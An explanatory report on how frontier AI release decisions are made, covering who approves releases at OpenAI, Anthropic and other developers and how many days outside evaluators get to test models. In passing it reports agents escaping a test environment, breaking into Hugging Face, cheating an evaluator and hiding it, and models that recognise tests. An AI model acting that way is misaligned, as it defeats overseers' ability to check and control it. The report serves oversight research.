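# How many people and how much review time high-stakes AI deployment decisions need

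## What does a decision to deploy an AI model consist of?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write code, summarise documents, plan a trip and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Before giving anyone access to a frontier model, the company that trained it has to decide that it is safe enough to use. The model may be able to help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and the company finds out whether it can by testing it before release or from events afterwards. It therefore matters how many people take part in the decision and how much time they have to examine the model first.

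The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such a model. They first train it for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, which sets its weights, the numerical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. They then refine it, usually by alternating further training with tests until the results meet their specification. Finally, they combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface, web access and filters against harmful requests. The system under review therefore keeps changing until late in the process, and the results of testing the model alone may not apply to the finished product.

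Lawmakers have defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A fixed number is easier to check than "most capable", but it doesn't adjust as the field advances, and the statute requires a state department to consider every year whether the definition needs updating.

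### From internal use to open weights

Deployment means putting a model into real use. It usually happens in steps, each with its own decision, and some steps are much harder for the developer to reverse than others.

The first is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Outsiders also know far less about how companies make this decision than about how they decide on a public release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Internal use does not count as deployment under the Californian statute, which defines "deploy" as making a model available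 to a third party, but large developers must still assess the risks of internal use and report on them to the state. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use.

A company can switch off an internal model at any time, but it is harder to undo the code the model wrote, the experiments it ran, and the successor that this work helped to build. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal deployments determine what future released models can do, without the public scrutiny that pushes companies to fix released products.

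The next group to get access is selected partners, such as security firms or a few large customers. The developer knows who they are and can withdraw their access, but cannot take back what they have already learned or built. A partner that uses the model for its own business is already part of a deployment, unlike an evaluator, who runs the model to help someone decide about deployment.

General release lets anyone who signs up use the model through an application or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. But withdrawal does not undo a break-in that the model has already assisted, and it hurts customers who have built products on the service.

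Unlike hosting a model, publishing its weights lets anyone download them, run them on private hardware, alter them and pass them on. Sites that distribute the weights can delete their copies, which will stop casual users, but determined ones will find copies elsewhere. The developer cannot see what people do with the model and cannot make them install corrections. It also cannot rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid such safeguards. It concludes that the same ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one.

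A developer can take these steps in order and stop at any of them. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, a Chinese company, released its model GLM-5.3. Z.AI first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and released the weights once the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Z.AI staff co-wrote the framework, so this is the developer's own account. Still, it shows that "should this model be released?" is often too coarse a question, because a model may be suitable for fifty partners to use but not for anyone to download.

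### Tests, safety frameworks and system cards

A pre-deployment test is an attempt to find out, before a given step, what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Some tests are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. In an uplift trial, novices attempt a task with and without the model, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helped.

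If testers get dangerous help out of a model, the ability is there, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or the testers may have lacked the skill, tools or time to bring it out. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary question-and-answer testing as a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and want open-weight developers to attack their own models by retraining them for harm before anyone else does. A newer problem is that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so good behavior in a test may not carry over.

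A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It usually centres on conditional promises, such as adding specified protections before release if a model can give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All twelve contained some provision for accountability, nine stated conditions for halting a deployment, and nine set out when or how often to test. Most of these promises are voluntary, and outsiders have so far done only limited checks on compliance.

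A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, results and safeguards. California's law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. A large developer's report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In AGORA's copy of the law, the list of required contents does not expressly include who approved the release, who objected, or how many days the testers had. Those facts belong in a decision record, the written account of who decided, on what evidence and against what objections, and a company can publish a long and candid system card without keeping one.

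European guidance goes a little further, with a code of practice for general-purpose AI that calls for developers to give their reasons for proceeding. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a more demanding document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Other industries have long used safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues doubt how well the method suits AI, because nobody has fully listed AI's hazards and a neat argument about known dangers can falsely reassure people about unknown ones.

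### False approval and false refusal

A deployment decision is wrong if it approves a model that should have been held back (a false approval) or holds back a model that should have been deployed (a false refusal).

The downside of false approval is the harm that follows. Senate Bill 53 indicates the scale of harm lawmakers have in mind by setting the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

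A false refusal deprives people of the good the model would have done. Tse and colleagues list groups that lose out when open weights are withheld: defenders who could have searched their own networks for weaknesses, safety researchers who need to look inside a model, hospitals or firms that aren't allowed to send their data off-site, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. These losses don't appear in incident reports. A long review of a model that turns out to be harmless is also a small false refusal, because it delays the model's benefits.

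A little arithmetic shows how the two errors pull against each other. Let *p* be the chance that the model ought to be held back, *a* the chance that the review approves such a model anyway, and *r* the chance that it refuses a model that ought to go out. If a false approval costs *A* and a false refusal costs *R*, then

expected cost = *p* × *a* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *R*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 5%, *A* is 100 and *R* is 10. A small review misses 40% of bad models and refuses 5% of good ones, for an expected loss of about 2.5. A larger review, with more reviewers and more people who can refuse, misses 20% and refuses 10%. Its expected loss is just under 2, so the larger review is better. Now suppose the company could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, which cuts *A* to 20. The expected loss is then about 0.9 with the small review and 1.2 with the larger one,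 so the small review is better. How much review a step needs therefore depends partly on how easily the company can reverse it. A company that applies the same review to a trial with ten partners and to the publication of weights is probably reviewing the trial too much or the publication too little.

### Which people, and which days

A count of the people who reviewed a model before release can combine at least five groups: those who know that the model exists and a launch is coming, those who see the test results, those who are asked for an opinion that the company can disregard, those who have to approve, and those who can stop the release. Usually fewer people see the test results than know about the launch, and some of them read the full results while others get a colleague's summary.

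The power to approve a deployment can be separate from the power to stop it, depending partly on the voting rule. If three executives must all agree, any one of them can block the launch, but if two votes are enough, none of them can block it alone. A company might also let its head of security halt a launch without giving them a vote on whether to proceed. After the launch, someone else may be able to stop the model, such as an engineer on duty who can cut off access at night, but nobody can once the weights are public.

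The groups only partly overlap. An external evaluator may understand the results better than anyone in the company but have no say in the release, and a board member with the authority to stop it may never have seen a result. That authority is also of little use to someone who learns of a problem on the morning of the launch.

Review time can refer to three quantities. The review period is the calendar time from when reviewers receive a model to the decision to deploy it. Hands-on access is the part of that period in which an evaluator can run the model. The rest is spent on contracts, accounts, technical preparation, writing up and meetings. The third quantity is the number of days left, once the findings are in, to fix the problems and test again. Ziosi and colleagues explain that, under risk-management standards, a developer should reassess the risk after a repair and, if it is still unacceptable,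 repair the model again, halt the deployment or recall the model. If no days are left for this, the developer can only delay the launch or list the finding in the system card as a known limitation.

Public figures for review time generally measure calendar time. For example, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a US executive order of June 2, 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess certain frontier models before trusted partners receive them, with general release typically later still. The 30-day limit doesn't specify how many of those days an evaluator spends with a working model.

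### An invented release

Suppose that a company announces that forty people took part in a thirty-day review of its new model. The review went as follows.

| Days | What happened | People | Could evaluators run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company put the model on a secure server and told 34 employees and 6 external evaluators about it | 40 | No |
| 2–11 | Lawyers settled the evaluators' contracts; engineers created accounts and connected the test software | 6 evaluators waiting | No |
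| 12–16 | The evaluators tested the model and found a way around one safeguard | 6 | Yes |
| 17–20 | The evaluators wrote up their results | 6 | No |
| 21–22 | Fifteen employees received a two-page summary; nine of them gave an opinion | 15, then 9 | No |
| 23–29 | Engineers rebuilt the faulty safeguard | 5 | No |
| 30 | Four executives read the full results and approved the release, which needed all four signatures | 4 | No |

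The announcement is accurate, since forty people knew about the model and thirty days passed. But only the six evaluators and four executives saw the full results, and of those ten people, only the executives could stop the release. The evaluators had the model for five days, so external testing came to 30 person-days, compared with 1,200 if forty people had worked for thirty days. The rebuilt safeguard, which the public will encounter, had no external testing because the engineers finished it on day 29.

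Nobody in this story hid anything or broke a rule, and part of the problem would have been easy to fix. If the lawyers and engineers had done their work before day 1, the evaluators could have had fifteen days with the model instead of five, without delaying the launch. Or they could have kept their five days, reported ten days sooner, and had time to test the new safeguard.

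## Who decides on a release today, and how many people see the evidence?

The invented release needed four signatures, but a real one at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, needs a single decision by the chief executive or someone they designate. Many more people test the model, write reports and give advice, and a board can step in. At some other large developers, it is hard to tell from the published policies who holds any of these roles.

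### OpenAI

The rules for approving a release are in an appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety framework, in its version of April 2025. The procedure has four steps:

1. Staff test the model and describe what it can do in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs protections, they set out the planned ones in a Safeguards Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, reads the reports, judges how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, and sends the leadership a recommendation with reasons.
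3. The chief executive or the designee decides whether to deploy, and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

The advisory group has less power than its place in this sequence suggests. The leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The leadership can also decide without the group, which expressly has no power to "filibuster". There is a sensible case for this rule, because otherwise the group could block a launch just by failing to meet. But the rule also lets the chief executive skip the group's advice when it would be least welcome.

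The board has more power. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In September 2026 it gained a new member, Christiano, who wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on condition that directors of the new corporation consider only its mission in safety and security decisions.

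The appendix gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" but sets no deadline for telling the committee about an upcoming release or showing it the test results.

More people can learn about the evidence than can act on it. In principle, any OpenAI employee can ask before a launch for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, excluding highly sensitive material. But employees have to know that there is something to ask for. For major deployments, OpenAI also commits to publishing results and its reasons for going ahead.

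These rules may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", its label for capabilities that could create a new kind of severe harm. But OpenAI seems to have applied that label before updating the framework. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework post.

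A rewrite would probably also affect OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers readers to the same appendix for further detail on deployment decisions. The framework, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, gives the board of OpenAI Ireland oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes.

The people who produce the evidence have also changed. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model has to pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves to external use. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group,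 whereas in the 2025 version the group's duties included reviewing every deployment within the framework's scope. The word "may" could be loose drafting in a blog post, or it could mean that the group now sees only some decisions.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two executives jointly decided on releases under version 2.2 of the company's framework, from May 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received reports on capabilities and safeguards. The officer's duties included approving deployment decisions and making sure that the policy had enough resources. The two executives then shared their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. Internal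 teams could inform the decision "in some circumstances", but no standing committee advised on it.

Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Under version 3.0, it publishes Risk Reports on how dangerous its models are and why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's because both bodies must approve the decision beforehand, while OpenAI's board has to notice a decision and reverse it. However, the check applies only when the decision rests partly on marginal risk, and Anthropic writes the assessment that determines whether it does.

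Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in April, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, includes provisions on how to select those reviewers, the timing of their reviews, and their access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's process for reviewing models before internal deployment. It also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review shouldn't count toward the number of reviewers, because the assessment is about Anthropic's own models.

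### Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, read the frameworks of twelve companies. The frameworks from Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta leave larger gaps.

At Amazon, when a result exceeds a critical capability threshold, the team that runs the tests reports it to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the team that developed the model. One of the three recipients, the senior vice president, is therefore responsible for the project under review. This rule doesn't require the team to report a result just below the threshold. Meta mentions a leadership team and brings in outside experts "where relevant". Google DeepMind mentions governance reviews without identifying who conducts them, and aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material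 risk to public safety.

In the table, "not disclosed" means Stelling and colleagues found little or nothing on the point in the company's framework and scored it at 10% or less. The last three rows are based on their assessment, and later revisions to the frameworks may have filled some of the gaps.

| Company | Who advises or challenges | Who approves | Who can overrule, or must consent | Who else learns of the results |
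|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board can reverse | Board committee; staff, in summary and on request; the public, for major deployments |
| Anthropic | Internal teams, in some circumstances (version 2.2) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | Board and Trust must consent if the case rests partly on marginal risk (version 3.0) | Board and Trust; staff and public, in summary |
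| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | A governance review; reviewers not disclosed | Not disclosed | Government authorities in serious cases, as an aim |
| Amazon | Not disclosed | Senior leadership receives results above the critical threshold | Not disclosed | Senior vice president for the model team, chief security officer, legal counsel |
| Meta | Outside experts, "where relevant" | A leadership team, with few details | Not disclosed | Company leaders from several disciplines |

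On paper, one person decides at OpenAI, and two did at Anthropic under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues found a dedicated management committee for AI risk at only one of the twelve companies, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Its four members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs the team that builds the model.

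Leaving the decision to one person can be reasonable. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that every consequential AI decision should have one identifiable owner, because committees tend to blur responsibility and afterwards nobody can explain why the decision went as it did. However, they want that person's name on the record, whereas OpenAI's framework allows for a designee without committing the company to say publicly who it was. They also want somebody else to have the power to stop the decision. At most laboratories, in their view, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to place inside their companies would see more than outsiders do now, but that access alone would not give them the power to stop a release.

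### People appointed to disagree

An executive who makes the final decision alone may still decide well if someone has the job of arguing against it. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had such people as part of a wider assessment, which scored each company's framework on 65 criteria they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not address and 100% on one it addressed in exemplary detail. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

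The frameworks cover how a company reaches a decision much better than who may challenge it. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for their protocols for deciding whether to proceed. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic got a substantial score, 75%, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. Risk managers elsewhere usually separate these jobs, because someone who has approved a deployment is poorly placed to challenge it independently.

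OpenAI, G42 and the chipmaker NVIDIA each scored 50% for having functions that can challenge management. Anthropic and Meta scored 25%, and the other seven companies, including Google DeepMind and Amazon, scored 10% or less. OpenAI got its score for its Safety Advisory Group, though Stelling and colleagues noted that the leadership can act without it. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit because it had committed to a roughly annual outside review, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

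These scores have limitations. NVIDIA got its 50% for interviewing engineering teams about risks, the same score OpenAI got for a standing committee, so the scale does not measure how much power a challenger has. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and G42 came second on governance with 38%, behind Anthropic's 49%. The researchers scored documents rather than what companies do in practice, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

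The zeros are probably more informative than the middling scores, because a company that has appointed someone to contradict its executives would usually want outsiders to know. But it has a reason to keep quiet. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and leaving a commitment out of the framework avoids that risk.

All twelve companies also scored 0% on a criterion for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. An evaluator who finds a serious fault may therefore need the developer's permission to tell anyone.

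### When someone objects

Objections from a company's own researchers do sometimes hold back a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that it did so because of concerns its researchers had raised. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont called the decision a delay, while CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, described it as a choice not to release the model. OpenAI's own post in November fits a delay better, because in it the company describes holding models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

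The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developers conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A company would normally like to have something new to show there, so the refusal to release was a real sacrifice. But other circumstances made it easier than most. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and added two more models to the range the week before, so it wasn't short of products. It had been under scrutiny since July, when its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also just endorsed a call from Anthropic's leaders to slow development down, so any researchers who objected that month were asking him to do what he had already recommended in public.

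It is also unclear how many people it took to reach the decision. Jain's statement gives the reason for it but does not identify who made it, how many researchers had objected or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. A company that wanted to copy the result would need to know whether one persistent expert was enough or whether it took fifty people and a concerned board.

Three former employees describe a worse climate for objections at the same company. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body. They said they had been able to disagree openly while they worked there, but that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three had worked on safety. Wang had co-led the safety-case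 programme, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

This is one side of an employment dispute. The three deny being the source of a press leak, and OpenAI may have had reasons unrelated to dissent. But the effect they describe doesn't depend on those reasons. If employees can't tell which conduct will get them fired, some will keep their doubts to themselves, and the advisory group will receive weaker evidence even though the procedure hasn't changed. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees also signed a petition for "pacing" the frontier. That is a large group, but signing doesn't give any of them a vote on a release under the framework.

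Employees can also see evidence without recognising what it means. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a brief by a United Nations scientific panel on the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A count of the people who had seen the evidence in May would correctly include those engineers, but it would be a poor measure of how well OpenAI was reviewing its systems at the time.

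Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They prefer this to a count of stopped releases, because a good challenge often leads to a repair long before anyone needs to stop a release. OpenAI already keeps much of the data needed, since its framework requires a record of the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and of the group's decision and reasoning. But the framework does not commit the company to publishing how often the chief executive followed the group's advice, rejected it or went ahead without asking. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the group has a real share in OpenAI's decisions or whether the chief executive makes them alone.

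## How much time do reviewers get today?

For most frontier models, nobody has published how long outside testers had with the model before its release. The published figures are usually between three working days and three weeks.

miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post, gathers these figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. The blogger spot-checked and corrected it, and still advises readers to go to the originals. In the table below, the access figures for Claude Opus 4.6 itself come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The other rows are as miclchen quotes them and deserve less trust.

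The table lists four evaluators besides METR. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. Apollo Research looks for signs of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. The fourth column gives the time an evaluator spent testing, and the fifth gives the calendar time from first access to release. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

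| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time spent testing | First access to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | – |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Red-teamers | – | About two and a half months |
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | METR | 12 days | 15 days |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | METR | 6 days | 9 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly within one week | – |
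| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 11 days |
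| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | CAISI | One week each for biology and cybersecurity | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Apollo Research | – | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | – |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same work, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

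Review time has risen as well as fallen between releases. METR had one week with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5 six months later, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days between two releases ten weeks apart, though the institute may have set itself a smaller task the second time. Among the rows since 2025, only GPT-5's calendar gap reaches 20 working days, the period that a European code of practice treats as appropriate for most serious risks.

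Some of the dates also show how long a company had to act on the evaluators' findings. METR finished its work on the o1 models three days before OpenAI released them, and gave preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before GPT-5's release. Three days is long enough to read a report and postpone a launch, but probably too short to retrain a model and test it again.

### The missing models

The compilation ends in April 2026, so it omits later models such as GPT-6 Astra regardless of what their developers published. It also omits many earlier models because nobody disclosed how long their evaluators had, and those missing disclosures could make typical review times look longer or shorter than they were.

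Companies have more reason to publish a long testing period than a short one. The table also leaves out models that no outsider tested, for which the testing time was zero. Both effects make testing times in the table look longer than they are across the industry. On the other hand, evaluators often mention time as a caveat to their results, as METR did when it wrote that it had done its o3 work in "only three weeks". Evaluators with plenty of time have less reason to mention it, which would make testing times look shorter than they are.

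Contracts may also prevent some figures from being published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, who must get written approval before publishing research based on an unreleased model. The terms of the agreements are also confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR has been able to publish its dates. But if a contract sets the length of access, an evaluator who thinks it was too short may need OpenAI's permission to disclose it.

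Every row except the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro concerns OpenAI or Anthropic, and none covers Meta, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. The typical frontier model probably gets less outside testing than these rows suggest, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that arrange such testing and write about it.

### The GPT-4o launch

GPT-4o has one of the longest periods in the table, but a different test of the model is the best-known case of rushed testing.

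OpenAI gave outside red-teamers successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024. OpenAI wrote in a safety update that more than 70 external experts took part, and by miclchen's account the work went on until late June, six weeks after the launch. But the new tests for catastrophic risks that OpenAI had promised under its Preparedness Framework took one week. GPT-4o was the first big model to go through them.

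The account comes from a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt rushed to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of them complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

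A representative of the Preparedness team gave a more favourable account. He had seen in April that time would be tight and had agreed a fallback with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before, the team held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. He thought the week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that it had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

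The fallback makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI had committed to a date but kept some choice about which model to launch. The fallback could not protect against a problem that takes longer than a week to find. It also did little to help the people who had to interpret the results. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group in advance that it would have limited time to analyse them.

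Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the report doesn't describe any danger that the tests missed. The complaint was about what would have happened with a worse model. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, but said the company hadn't cut corners and would allow more time in future.

### From months to days

Eleven months after the GPT-4o launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com noted in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, who described short deadlines for both OpenAI's staff and outside groups.

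OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, while some o3 testers had less than a week. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that one person who had worked on testing o3 said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. Another source recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing.

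The fault that GPT-4's testers took two months to find is the report's best argument for long tests, because they would have missed it in a one-week review. But they were working out how to test such a model as they went along. People who already have the questions, the software and some experience of earlier models should find the same fault sooner. METR also worked on o3 for about three weeks, so "days" does not describe everyone's access. The report is good evidence that some testers had very little time, but weaker evidence that testing in general shrank by as much as the drop from six months to a week.

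The sources also complained about which tests OpenAI ran. The company had committed to building specially trained versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards tasks such as designing a biological weapon. This takes custom data, further training and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. Slow, expensive tests are the natural ones to drop when time is short, but they may best show what a determined attacker could do.

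OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required the special training runs, and it defended testing unfinished versions of a model, which a former employee had called bad practice.

### What evaluators could not find out

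Three outside evaluators tested Claude Opus 4.6 and learned very different amounts, which makes it the clearest example of what a short test can and cannot produce.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of the model on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, ten days before release. Apollo's preliminary tests found no serious misalignment, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial new experiments. These would have taken significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary that Apollo co-wrote, Anthropic told readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

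UK AISI had only three working days and did produce findings. It used a prepared set of tasks to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, compared it with two earlier Claude models, and found no sabotage. However, it ran into the same difficulty as Apollo. The model seldom mentioned being tested during these tasks, but when asked to pick out the test from a pair of conversations, it was right 80% of the time. UK AISI warned that this might have affected the results, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

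CAISI used one of its two weeks to set the model hundreds of cybersecurity challenges and to see how well it could help experts with real work. In the process, CAISI found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in existing software. A week was enough for a lot of useful testing. Apollo, however, needed time to invent new tests because the existing ones no longer worked well on this model.

Anthropic's staff also worked under time pressure, and they used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with the tests meant to detect misalignment, and that hurried engineers may accept code they don't fully understand. It did not consider the risk significant for this model, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. That finding presumably relied in part on evaluations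 the model had helped to debug, so the reassurance is slightly circular.

There is a smaller example in a trial in which biology experts used Claude to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic counted the critical errors in their protocols, and few errors would have been a sign of danger. The groups had different amounts of time:

| Model the experts used | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
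|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

Errors fall as the number of days increases, even though Opus 4.6 is the newest of the three models. Three groups are too few to prove that the extra days were responsible, but Anthropic noted that the different conditions might explain some of the differences. If they do, Opus 4.6 looked a little safer than its predecessor because its users had one day less. Anthropic would have reached the same verdict either way, since its threshold for concern was an average below 1.8.

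### Testing a model that nobody will use

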